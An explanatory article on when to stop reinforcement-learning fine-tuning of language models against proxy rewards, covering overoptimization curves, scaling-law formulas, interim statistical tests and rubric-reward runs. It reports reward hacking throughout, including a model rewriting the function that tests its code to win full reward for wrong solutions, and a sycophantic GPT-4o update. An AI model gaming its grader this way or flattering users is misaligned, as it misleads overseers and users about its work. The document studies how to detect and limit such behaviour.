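# Stopping rules for optimizing language models against a proxy reward

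## Proxy rewards, overoptimization and the decision to stop

Developers of large language models usually follow the initial training on text with reinforcement learning. The model answers prompts, an automated grader scores the answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that later answers score higher. Because the score only approximates what the developers want, the model often improves for a time and then gets worse while its score continues to rise, so someone has to decide when to end the run. Clinical investigators face a similar decision when they examine a trial's results before the trial is over, and medical statisticians have spent decades working out rules for it. In both fields, a stopping rule is set in advance and specifies which results end the trial or the training run.

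### Fine-tuning against a proxy reward

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described a procedure that many later projects have adapted. They started with GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to predict the next word of internet text, and trained it further to imitate answers written by hired labelers. The labelers then ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt, and the team used these rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a labeler would prefer. In the last step, the language model answered prompts from a set of about 31,000 without human labels, and the reward model scored the answers in place of the labelers.

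A reward model assigns a number r(x, y) to an answer y given a prompt x. Most use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability that a person prefers the first answer to the second:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred, and an answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73 percent chance. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that only the differences between scores carry information, so a score of 5 means nothing by itself.

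The update also works by comparison. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026), the model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. If there were only four answers, with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the average would be 3 and the differences would be −2, −1, 0 and 3. The algorithm then changes the model's weights to make answers like the fourth more likely and answers like the first two less likely. An answer's quality affects the update only through its score. The runs repeated this process for 200 steps, with 32 prompts per step.

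The proxy reward is the score that the algorithm maximizes. It may come from a learned reward model, from another language model acting as judge, or from a program such as a test suite for code. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, explain why each is imperfect. A learned reward model reduces varied human preferences to one number and gives weight to surface features, such as an authoritative tone, that often accompanied approval in its training data. An AI judge passes on its own blind spots. Tests and answer checkers grade only the outcome, so a lucky guess earns as much as a sound derivation.

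*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) measured a reward model's bias toward longer summaries. Labelers made small edits to improve summaries. When the edits made a summary shorter, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4 percent of the time, but the reward model gave it the higher score only 62.6 percent of the time. Training against that reward model pushes a language model toward longer summaries whether or not the length helps.

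### Gold reward, distance and overoptimization

Gold reward is the quality the developer actually wants, or the best available measure of it, and training never optimizes it directly. Human ratings are the obvious measure, but they are expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels. Baldo and colleagues used an external benchmark. All of these measures are imperfect; human labelers, for instance, sometimes choose an answer that only appears to do what they intended.

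A developer measures gold reward at checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. Each measurement, called a gold evaluation, uses prompts held out from training.

It also helps to know how far the model has moved from where it began, which is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model. This is the average, over answers the trained model writes, of the natural logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability for the answer and the starting model's, measured in nats. If the starting model opens half of its replies with "Okay" and the trained model opens 90 percent of them that way, the divergence for this choice alone is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats.

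Gao and colleagues used the square root of the KL divergence, which they called the optimization distance d. In their runs, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. The distance is useful within one training method but poor for comparing methods, since a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter a model's behavior while adding little KL divergence.

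Many developers reduce the reward in proportion to the model's KL divergence from its starting point, to discourage answers that the reward model cannot score reliably. They still need to choose a stopping point. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the penalty acted much like stopping early, because gold reward depended on the KL divergence, whatever the size of the penalty. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

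Overoptimization is the stage of training in which proxy reward still rises while gold reward falls. Stiennon and colleagues demonstrated it with human labelers by training summarization models with progressively weaker KL penalties, which let the models move further from the starting model. Labelers liked the summaries better after light optimization and worse after heavy optimization, and the reward model's scores eventually became negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

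In 2026, Baldo and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a model to act as a clinical counselor, using a reward model built from psychologists' judgments. The counselor's average score on MindEval, a benchmark of mental health support conversations, peaked at 3.69 and had fallen to 3.37 after 200 steps, while the reward model's score kept climbing. Over the run, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60 percent. This habit is an example of reward hacking, which is behavior that earns proxy reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Researchers often use "reward hacking" and "overoptimization" as synonyms, although reward hacking is a kind of behavior and overoptimization is a stage of training.

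### Why validation loss does not reveal the decline

Stiennon and colleagues described the decline as overfitting, but the two differ, and the difference matters because overfitting has a standard remedy. A network that trains too long on a fixed set of examples begins to memorize them, so its error on those examples keeps falling while its error on new ones rises. To catch this, the developer sets some examples aside as a validation set, measures the error on them at intervals, and stops training when that error rises. Prechelt's *Early Stopping* (1998) compared 14 versions of this rule across 1,296 training runs. All 14 assume that error on the validation set will resemble error in real use.

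Holding back prompts does not correct overoptimization, because the fault lies in the proxy reward. In overfitting, as Lambert explains in *Over Optimization*, the same measure gives diverging results on two sets of data. But an overoptimized model has become better at earning the proxy reward on new prompts as well as old ones.

Held-out proxy reward can reveal memorization, but not whether the proxy rewards the right thing. In a run reported in *PIPer* (2025), a language model learned to write scripts that set up software environments, and an AI judge supplied the reward. Training and validation reward rose together with only a small gap between them. This is good evidence against memorization but no evidence about the judge, because the two would also rise together if the judge were rewarding the wrong thing. The "Okay" habit shows this more directly, since Baldo and colleagues counted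 it in replies to 1,000 conversations outside the training data.

A reward model's validation loss, its error in predicting preferences it was not trained on, cannot indicate when a particular run has gone too far, because it is fixed once the reward model is trained. It might help a developer choose between reward models, but the evidence for this is mixed. Gao and colleagues found weak support for the idea that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust to optimization. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained several reward models that differed only in their random seeds, and the one with the highest validation loss was one of those that did not lead to overoptimization.

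A stopping rule based on validation loss can also end training too early. In the imitation stage, Ouyang and colleagues found that validation loss began to worsen after one pass through the data, but further training still improved human ratings.

Prechelt's reasoning still applies if gold evaluations replace validation error, but noise remains a problem. One of Prechelt's error curves went through 16 local minima before severe overfitting began, so a chance fluctuation would have triggered a rule that stopped training at the first rise. Gold evaluations fluctuate too, and a developer needs some way to tell a real decline from an unlucky sample of prompts or raters.

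### Interim analysis and hypothesis tests

In an interim analysis, investigators examine a trial's data before data collection ends, under a rule they fixed beforehand. In MADIT II, a trial of implanted defibrillators in heart patients, the investigators stopped after 1,232 patients had joined, because an interim analysis showed 31 percent fewer deaths among those with the device. Developers can monitor a training run in a similar way, examining the gold evaluation results at scheduled points, called looks, and deciding at each one whether to continue. The analogy is imperfect because a trial's treatment normally stays the same between analyses, while the model keeps changing.

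Suppose a developer judges each new checkpoint against a saved reference checkpoint. Raters compare the two checkpoints' answers to 400 held-out prompts and prefer the new checkpoint's answer on 180 of them, or 45 percent. To test whether the model has become worse, the developer starts from the null hypothesis that it has not, which in its simplest version means that raters favor each checkpoint equally often. Even if that were true, the count would rarely be exactly 200. The standard error measures how much the result typically varies by chance. Here it is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points, so the observed 45 percent is two standard errors below an even split.

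Suppose the rule is to stop the run when the measured preference rate is 45 percent or lower. Its false-positive rate, the probability of stopping when the null hypothesis is true, is about 2.5 percent. Its power is the probability of stopping when the rate has really declined by a given amount. If the true rate has dropped to 45 percent, about half of results fall above the threshold, so the power is only about one half. A result above 45 percent would therefore be weak evidence that the rate has not declined.

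Using 1,600 prompts halves the standard error. A rule that stops at two standard errors below an even split, now 47.5 percent, then detects the same decline about 98 percent of the time, with about the same false-positive rate. These figures apply to a single check. Each additional check makes a false positive more likely, so trial statisticians set stricter thresholds when they plan several checks.

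### Three decisions and two errors

The word "stopping" covers three decisions: when to halt the run, which checkpoint to keep, and whether to resume training with a repaired reward.

After stopping, a developer can return to an earlier checkpoint, which is called rollback. Prechelt's rules all stop training some time after the best point, then restore the weights that had the lowest validation error. Developers of language models do the same. For one of the supervised models in *HelpSteer3* (2025), the team saved a checkpoint every 200 steps over a run of 1,858 steps and found the best validation performance at step 1,400. The choice of checkpoint depends on what the developer counts as gold. According to Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, the makers of the open model Olmo 3 released a checkpoint with higher scores in mathematics, code and reasoning rather than others that did better on chat benchmarks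 with an AI judge.

Stopping a run does not fix the faulty reward. Before resuming, a team can collect fresh comparisons on the current model's answers and retrain the reward model. Retraining as often as possible is not necessarily best. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), more policy updates before each retraining gave a better final reward. A resumed run also needs its own stopping rule, because the model can still overoptimize the retrained reward. Baldo and colleagues started with about 30,000 comparisons and added about 15,000 that targeted the bad habits they had found. The new reward model scored 78.6 percent on the preference test set, against 78.5 percent for the old one. When they trained a model against it from the start, the benchmark score again rose and then fell, and the model developed mostly different bad habits.

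A false stop ends a run whose gold reward has not fallen, so the developer loses any improvement still to come. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated a computing cluster on which some reinforcement learning runs declined after a peak and others improved to the end. A rule that ended every such run at a fixed point, either halfway or 65 percent of the way through, cut short 64.5 percent of the runs that would have improved to the end. It also saved the most computing time of any rule they tried, so it would look best if judged on computing costs alone. A saved checkpoint lets the developer resume the run in principle, but the developer seldom learns that the stop was false, because finding out would require continuing the run.

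A late stop means a long detection delay, which is the training between the start of the decline and the stop. The most direct effect of this delay is wasted computing time. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days to fine-tune their larger model. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, when no rule ended runs early, about a third of all computing time went to training runs past their peak.

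Whether stopping late also lowers quality depends on which checkpoint the team releases. A team that can identify its best checkpoint loses only computing time, but one that keeps the last checkpoint, or cannot find the peak among noisy evaluations, may release a worse model. Missing a decline altogether is worse still. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that approved of nearly anything users told it, and withdrew it three days later. Lambert recounts that the benchmarks looked good and test users preferred the new version, but no evaluation tracked sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. No stopping threshold based on the existing evaluations would have caught the decline.

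For a given amount of evaluation, a developer can usually stop fewer healthy runs only by missing more declining ones, and vice versa. Zhang and colleagues proposed ending a run after two consecutive falls in its evaluation score. In their simulation, this rule stopped 1.5 percent of healthy runs and 99 percent of declining ones, though these figures depend on how noisy they made the evaluations. When they required four consecutive falls, the rule stopped at most two of the 200 runs, healthy or declining. Quality in the declining runs peaked between 55 and 75 percent of the way through, and evaluations took place every 15 percent of the run, so only about three came after the peak.

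## How true quality rises and falls with optimization

The differences between checkpoints are small, so tracing the decline takes a great many labels. Gao and colleagues got theirs from the 6-billion-parameter reward model that stood in for human raters. They sampled pairs of answers from a language model, and the reward model labeled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They held back a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

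They then optimized language models against these proxies using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling involves no training. The model writes n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, so a larger n means more optimization. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the starting model is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Since reward scores have no natural zero, the team set the starting model's average gold score to zero and rescaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of one.

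### Two formulas for gold reward

Gold reward rose and then fell under both methods, but along different curves. With d for the optimization distance, the fitted formulas are:

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b ln d)

Best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

Here R is the gain in gold reward over the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. The constant a sets the initial gain per unit of distance (at d = 1 in the reinforcement learning formula), and b sets how quickly this rate falls.

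The team found both formulas by trial and error, so the case for them depends on how well they predict new data. The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the curve continued as the formula predicted. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the constants to the early part of each run and checked the formula against the later part. This is a weaker test because they had already seen whole runs when they chose the formula. The reinforcement learning formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right at the very start of training. Replacing ln d with ln(1 + d) fixes this, but that version extrapolated worse.

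Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data, because random error in the proxy would not be enough to cause it. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are normally distributed and equally variable, selecting for high proxy scores raises gold reward half as fast as proxy reward but never lowers it. By contrast, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy learns to score longer answers higher and keeps doing so past the point where extra words help.

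The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and the peak can't be found from a single prompt. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 the top answer by proxy score was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34, and at n = 30,000 it was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55.

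### Where the peak lies and how flat it is

The formulas have direct consequences for stopping. For reinforcement learning, the slope of R is a − b − b ln d. Setting it to zero puts the peak at

d* = exp(a/b − 1)

and substituting this back gives a peak height of b d*. A run that stops at c times the peak distance has a gain of c d*(a − b ln d* − b ln c), which simplifies to b d* × c(1 − ln c). The share of the peak gain that survives is therefore c(1 − ln c), whatever the values of a and b.

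For best-of-n the peak is at d* = a/2b, its height is a²/4b, and the surviving share is c(2 − c). (A figure caption in the paper gives a/2b as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

| Stopping distance, as a multiple of d* | Share of peak gain, reinforcement learning | Share of peak gain, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 98% | 96% |
| 1.2 | 98% | 96% |
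| 1.5 | 89% | 75% |
| 2.0 | 61% | 0% |

Under reinforcement learning, the gain in true quality falls to zero at e (about 2.7) times the peak distance. Close to the peak, the loss grows with the square of the error, so stopping slightly too early or too late sacrifices very little of the gain. Training logs usually record the KL divergence itself, which is d², and on that scale the peak looks even flatter. A run whose KL divergence has doubled since the peak has lost only about 8 percent of its gain.

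Best-of-n loses more true quality than reinforcement learning for the same proportional overshoot, but in practice it is much harder to overshoot with. If the peak is at n = 100, doubling the distance d from there takes about five million answers per prompt. A reinforcement learning run needs only twice as many steps to double d, because d grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

### A running example

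A hypothetical reinforcement learning run has a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, round numbers chosen for illustration. Gold reward is measured in standard deviations of the starting model's scores. It peaks at 0.896 when the distance is d* = exp(1.5) = 4.48, a KL divergence of about 20 nats. The developer saves a checkpoint at each whole-number distance from 2 to 8.

| Distance d | KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward | Share of peak gain |
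|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.723 | 81% |
| 3 | 9 | 0.841 | 94% |
| 4 | 16 | 0.891 | 99% |
| 5 | 25 | 0.891 | 99% |
| 6 | 36 | 0.850 | 95% |
| 7 | 49 | 0.776 | 87% |
| 8 | 64 | 0.673 | 75% |

The checkpoints at 4 and 5 lie on opposite sides of the peak, and their gold rewards differ by less than 0.001. That difference is too small for any practical evaluation to detect, and too small for it to matter much which checkpoint the developer keeps.

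Suppose a developer gets gold scores for 400 answers from each checkpoint, the scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the samples are independent. The difference between two checkpoints then has a standard error of √(2/400), or about 0.07. At d = 6, gold reward is only 0.046 below its peak, which is less than one standard error. The fall reaches 1.7 standard errors at d = 7 and 3.2 at d = 8, when a quarter of the gain has been lost. A developer who waits for a single clear result would stop around d = 8 and would benefit from going back to an earlier checkpoint.

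### What moves the peak

Larger proxies delayed the decline. In the reinforcement learning runs, Gao and colleagues could keep a the same across all proxy sizes, while b fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Because b appears inside an exponential, a small reduction in it has a large effect on the peak. In the running example, reducing b from 0.20 to 0.18 moves the peak from 4.48 to 5.92 and raises its height from 0.896 to 1.065.

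More comparison data also helped, though the constants varied less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many distinct comparisons helped, but training on the same comparisons four times did not.

A language model with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but their gold rewards peaked at almost the same KL divergence. If this holds more widely, a developer could find the peak on a small model and apply the result to a large one that uses the same proxy. The team acknowledges that two model sizes are limited evidence for this.

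The KL penalty did not move the peak, and at any given KL divergence it only widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. In the running example, a penalty that makes the model settle at d = 4 would give the same 0.891 as stopping there, and a weaker penalty that lets it reach d = 7 before settling would give 0.776. Choosing the penalty is therefore another way to choose the stopping distance, and doing it well requires the same information.

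### The same curve without a reward model

Many developers now skip the separate reward model and use direct alignment, of which direct preference optimization (DPO) is the best-known version. These methods train on the human comparisons themselves, raising the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that true quality rises and then falls here too, although it isn't obvious what is being overoptimized when no learned model scores new answers during training. They trained summarization models of three sizes with three such methods and seven strengths of KL constraint. Their gold measure was how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset.

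The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. At 1.5 times the peak distance, the reinforcement learning formula predicts that 89 percent of the peak gain remains, while the quadratic in d predicts 75 percent. Both curves are flat near the peak, but how steeply quality falls beyond it is less certain, and a cautious developer would plan for the steeper fall.

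Model size made more difference here than it had for Gao and colleagues. The models with 1 billion parameters began to overoptimize almost immediately, while those with 6.9 billion were less prone to it. This is probably because in direct alignment the language model is also its own implicit reward model, so enlarging one enlarges the other.

Under the looser KL constraints, models usually did best within the first quarter of a single pass through the data, so a developer who evaluated only at the end of the pass would have missed the peak. Training produces the loss and the accuracy of the implicit reward without a separate evaluation, but for models of a given size, neither had any discernible relationship with the win rate.

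### When the curve has a different shape

Optimizing against an imperfect proxy does not always make true quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a proxy equal to the gold reward plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but doesn't change the ranking of answers, so choosing the highest-scoring answer does no harm, however many candidates there are. Harm depends on whether the proxy's errors favor the kinds of answers that optimization selects.

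Quality can also fall from the start. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's accuracy on 84 held-out questions dropped from 50 percent at step 15 to 33 percent at step 45 of a 476-step run, while the proxy reward rose. The KL divergence was still below 0.01 nats, so even a limit of one nat would not have prevented this drop. The sample is small, but a larger comparison also showed a decline. By the end of training, on 320 held-out examples, the model got 141 wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and only 4 right that it had previously answered incorrectly. Its answers had also gained citations, legal jargon and an average of 86 words.

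Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, worked out how gold reward can change as n rises in best-of-n and similar sampling methods. They rank the starting model's answers by proxy score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Raising n shifts the selection toward rank 1, so the outcome depends on how gold reward varies with rank. If gold reward equals the rank for the lowest 95 percent of answers and is zero for the top 5 percent, its average is 0.45 for a single answer, 0.62 for the best of four and 0.07 for the best of 50. Heavy selection can therefore eliminate most of the gold reward even when the proxy is right about 95 percent of answers, because the selected answer usually comes from the other 5 percent.

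They list four possible curves: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and steady decline. Their theorem states that, for any bounded gold reward, the average gold reward has at most one turning point as n increases. This does not hold for every bounded gold reward. For example, if gold reward is 1 for ranks between 0.5 and 0.6 and above 0.99, and 0 elsewhere, its average is 0.11 at n = 1, 0.13 at n = 2, 0.09 at n = 7 and 0.18 at n = 20, so it has two turning points. The proof applies a result about averages of a fixed function to a function that changes with n.

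The conclusion holds for best-of-n if gold reward has a single peak, meaning that quality improves with proxy score up to some point and worsens after it. This is plausible for many proxies, though a developer would have to check it. The condition matters because a rule that ends training after a confirmed fall would stop too early if quality were going to recover and climb past its old peak.

### Can the peak be predicted?

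A developer who knew d* in advance could stop there, and a rough estimate would do because the curve is nearly flat around its peak. Under the reinforcement learning formula, a run that stops 30 percent short of the peak distance, or 30 percent beyond it, keeps about 95 percent of the gain. Several groups have tried to estimate d* in advance.

For best-of-n, Khalaf and colleagues offer a one-time calibration called HedgeTune. The developer samples answers from the starting model, scores each with both the proxy and the gold measure, and converts the proxy scores to ranks. The algorithm then finds the n at which a slight increase no longer changes the average gold reward. In the example with the worthless top 5 percent, the solution is about 3.9, which rounds to 4. The team tested HedgeTune with small proxies trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels deliberately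 wrong. Where gold reward rose and then fell, it found a setting close to the peak. Because it searches for a single turning point, it could settle on the lower peak of a curve with two.

The calibration works because best-of-n only selects among answers that the starting model would write anyway. Reinforcement learning changes the model, but an idealized version of it also amounts to reweighting the starting model's answers. If training perfectly maximized reward minus λ times the KL divergence, the final model would write each answer with probability proportional to its original probability times e^(r/λ), where r is the proxy score. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to estimate the final model's gold reward before any training.

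For example, suppose the starting model writes four answers equally often, with proxy scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and gold scores of 0, 1, 2 and 1. The average gold score is 1.00 with no optimization. As the penalty weakens, the average rises to 1.17 at λ = 2 and 1.20 at λ = 1, then falls to 1.11 at λ = 0.5. As λ approaches zero, the model writes only the fourth answer and the average returns to 1.00. Anyone with gold scores for the starting model's answers could have predicted this rise and fall before optimizing.

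Two problems make it hard to choose a stopping point from this estimate. First, it converges slowly when the penalty is weak, which is when overoptimization happens. A handful of high-scoring answers then carry nearly all the weight, whereas fewer than a thousand samples per prompt were usually enough when the penalty was strong. Second, real training falls well short of the ideal that the estimate assumes. At every KL divergence Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested, three standard algorithms, including DPO, gained substantially less reward than the calculation allowed, while best-of-n came close to the limit. A real run may therefore peak at a different KL divergence from the ideal one. They also suggest using the estimate to choose between candidate reward models, which is a less demanding use.

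Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, connect the stopping distance to the amount of preference data. In their mathematical model, the gold rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and M comparisons are available. With a KL budget of K nats, no policy can gain more than σ√(2K). The data also limit the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so the data can at best identify the best of those, which is worth at most about σ√(2 ln M), ignoring how many of the answers suit a given prompt. The lower of these two limits applies, so a budget much smaller than ln M nats misses gains that the data could support, and a budget larger than ln M nats allows no further gain from the data.

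If this is right, ten times as many comparisons justify only 2.3 more nats of distance. To test the idea, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter gold model label up to 300,000 comparisons, then trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on subsets ranging from 600 comparisons to the full set. Each proxy's highest gold reward closely followed √(ln M), with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. For that proxy, ln M fit almost as well, at 0.990, and it fit slightly better when the labels were noisy. Both fit far better than growth in proportion to M or √M.

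These results support the formula for the height of the peak but do not test its location, which a stopping rule needs. The mathematical ceiling describes the best possible use of the data, so it implies a plateau rather than a decline. The experiments also used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, not reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a developer who used ln M as the limit for a reinforcement learning run would probably stop much too soon. With 30,000 comparisons, the limit would be about 10 nats, or d = 3.2. In the running example, stopping there would be early but would still secure about 95 percent of the gain.

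Another approach is to predict exploitation from earlier runs. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied models learning to solve programming problems in an environment with a loophole. They tried to predict the onset of exploitation, defined as the step at which at least half of the model's attempts exploit the loophole. Their simulator tracks the probabilities that the model solves each training problem, exploits the loophole or does neither. It learns from past runs how the results on one problem change those probabilities on the others. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then applied it to eight unseen training set-ups for a 4-billion-parameter model. Its prediction of the median onset was off by 11.3 percent on average. Estimating the median from five real runs of the same set-up gave an error of 23.5 percent, because repeated runs varied so much.

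That variation limits how well any forecast can predict a single run. The rate of exploitation before training was not a reliable guide either, since some models that began with more exploitation took longer to reach the halfway mark. The simulator also requires past runs in the same environment and a reliable way to recognize the exploit. It predicts when the exploit becomes dominant, which may not be when gold reward peaks. Its forecasts seem best suited to comparing set-ups and deciding when to start evaluating frequently.

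A developer could also extrapolate from the first few gold evaluations of the run. In the running example, suppose the developer evaluates 400 answers at each of d = 1, 2 and 3 and fits a and b to the results. The estimate of b then has a standard error of about 0.04. An error of that size would put the predicted peak at either 3.4 or 7.0, depending on its direction. Stopping at 3.4 would lose little of the gain, but stopping at 7.0 would lose about 13 percent of it. The early part of the curve gives only weak information about the bend, so such a forecast can help the developer schedule later gold evaluations but cannot replace them.

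### Retraining the reward model between rounds

A developer who retrains the proxy on fresh comparisons may be able to train for longer. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula would imply for k rounds of retraining and optimization, assuming that a and b stay the same and that the distances add up. If each round covers a distance of d/k, the total gain is

R = d(a − b ln d + b ln k)

Each round then peaks at the original d*, so k rounds multiply both the best total distance and the gain by k. In the running example, two rounds would reach a gain of 1.79 at a total distance of 8.96, where a single round would have fallen to about 0.55. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail for very short rounds and did not test the assumptions.

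In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a simulated gold model. In the first round, gold reward collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and fell below the starting model's level. In later rounds, gold reward stayed positive even at high KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed. But the improvements leveled off after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth under every variant they tried. The best results came from training each new proxy on all the comparisons collected so far and restarting the language model from its original state.

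The restart between rounds matters for deciding when to stop. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's model, as the formula of Gao and colleagues assumes, the model overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, although the proxy was new. Their rounds had a fixed length of 6,000 steps and ran past the peak, so the experiment does not show that short, well-timed rounds would fail. It does show that stopping late is riskier when training will continue. Because quality is nearly flat around its peak, a model slightly past it may score almost as well as the best checkpoint, but a model much further past it can be a poor starting point, even with a better reward. Rolling back before the next round is safer.

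### How far the formulas can be trusted

In most of these experiments, the gold reward is itself a reward model. This makes thousands of measurements practical but leaves out one source of error. A real proxy differs from the labels it learned from, and those labels differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues measured only the first difference, so true quality could peak earlier than their curves suggest. The gold and proxy models also shared an architecture and may have made some of the same mistakes, so optimization could exploit a weakness that doesn't show up in either score. Gao and colleagues saw similar-looking curves in a second environment, where models answer questions with the help of web pages, and the results of Rafailov and colleagues extend the pattern to a different judge and a different way of training. The pattern still needs to be tested with human raters, which Aouad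 and colleagues also leave for future work.

The other limitation, which has become more serious since 2022, is that the formulas may break down for models that can manipulate the proxy deliberately. Gao and colleagues warned of this, though they did not expect their own models to be capable of it. A smooth curve in d describes a model that drifts gradually into answers the proxy misjudges, but it fits less well when the model can change how it is graded. In one environment that Deng and colleagues built, the model could earn full reward for a wrong solution by writing its own version of the function that tested its code. Once a model finds such an exploit during training, the exploit can spread within a small part of the run, and constants fitted to earlier checkpoints would not predict this.

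## Declines seen in current training runs

The experiments behind the scaling laws used learned reward models, but in 2025 and 2026 many developers were training against test suites or rubrics. A rubric is a written list of criteria that a language model uses to grade each answer. In these runs, gold reward may peak and then fall over hundreds of steps, drop abruptly once the model finds an exploit, or never fall. A stopping rule has to work for all three patterns, because a developer rarely knows in advance which one a run will follow.

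### Slow declines under rubric rewards

A rubric is a checklist for grading answers to an open-ended task. For a question about the age at which children usually suffer a certain elbow injury, one criterion might require the correct age range and another a brief answer. The grader marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. An answer that meets criteria worth 3 and 2 points but misses one worth 5 earns a reward of 0.5.

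In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the model's answers to prompts from outside the training data. Sonnet costs 20 times as much, so the team could afford it for these periodic gold evaluations but not for grading every training answer.

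In the medical run of the largest model, the gold and proxy scores rose together at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score on the same prompts climbed to 72 percent. In the science run, the gold score peaked near step 200 and had fallen 21.5 points by step 600. The smaller models' gold scores also declined.

| Rubrics and model size | Peak gold score | Mean gold score, steps 400–600 |
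|---|---|---|
| Medical, 8 billion parameters | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medical, 4 billion | 27.9 | 23.2 |
| Medical, 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8 billion | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, 4 billion | 63.2 | 41.6 |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 50.3 | 34.4 |

Each peak is the highest of about 30 noisy measurements, so it probably overstates the model's best quality slightly. That could matter for the medical runs, but it can't explain a fall of 16 to 22 points in science. A gold judge that was too harsh by a constant amount couldn't explain the fall either, since it would lower every score equally. A judge whose errors changed with the model's style could explain it, but the answers themselves suggest a real decline. Late in training they consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and in the largest model's science run all of them reached the length limit.

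Yang and colleagues tried to slow the decline with dropout, randomly removing 30 or 50 percent of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every step so that no shortcut would raise the reward every time. With half the criteria removed, the largest model's late gold score was 2.0 points higher in medicine and 7.0 higher in science than without dropout. Its best checkpoint improved by only 0.3 points in medicine and 2.3 in science, so stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have captured most of the benefit. Dropout reduced the loss from stopping late but did not remove the need to stop early, since the science run with dropout still lost 16.4 points after its peak.

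Nearly all of these results come from single runs. The team repeated only one configuration, the 4-billion-parameter medical model with half the criteria removed, and its two late gold scores were 26.2 and 23.1. Repeating a run can therefore change the score by as much as the whole medical decline in the largest model, so small differences between methods are hard to trust.

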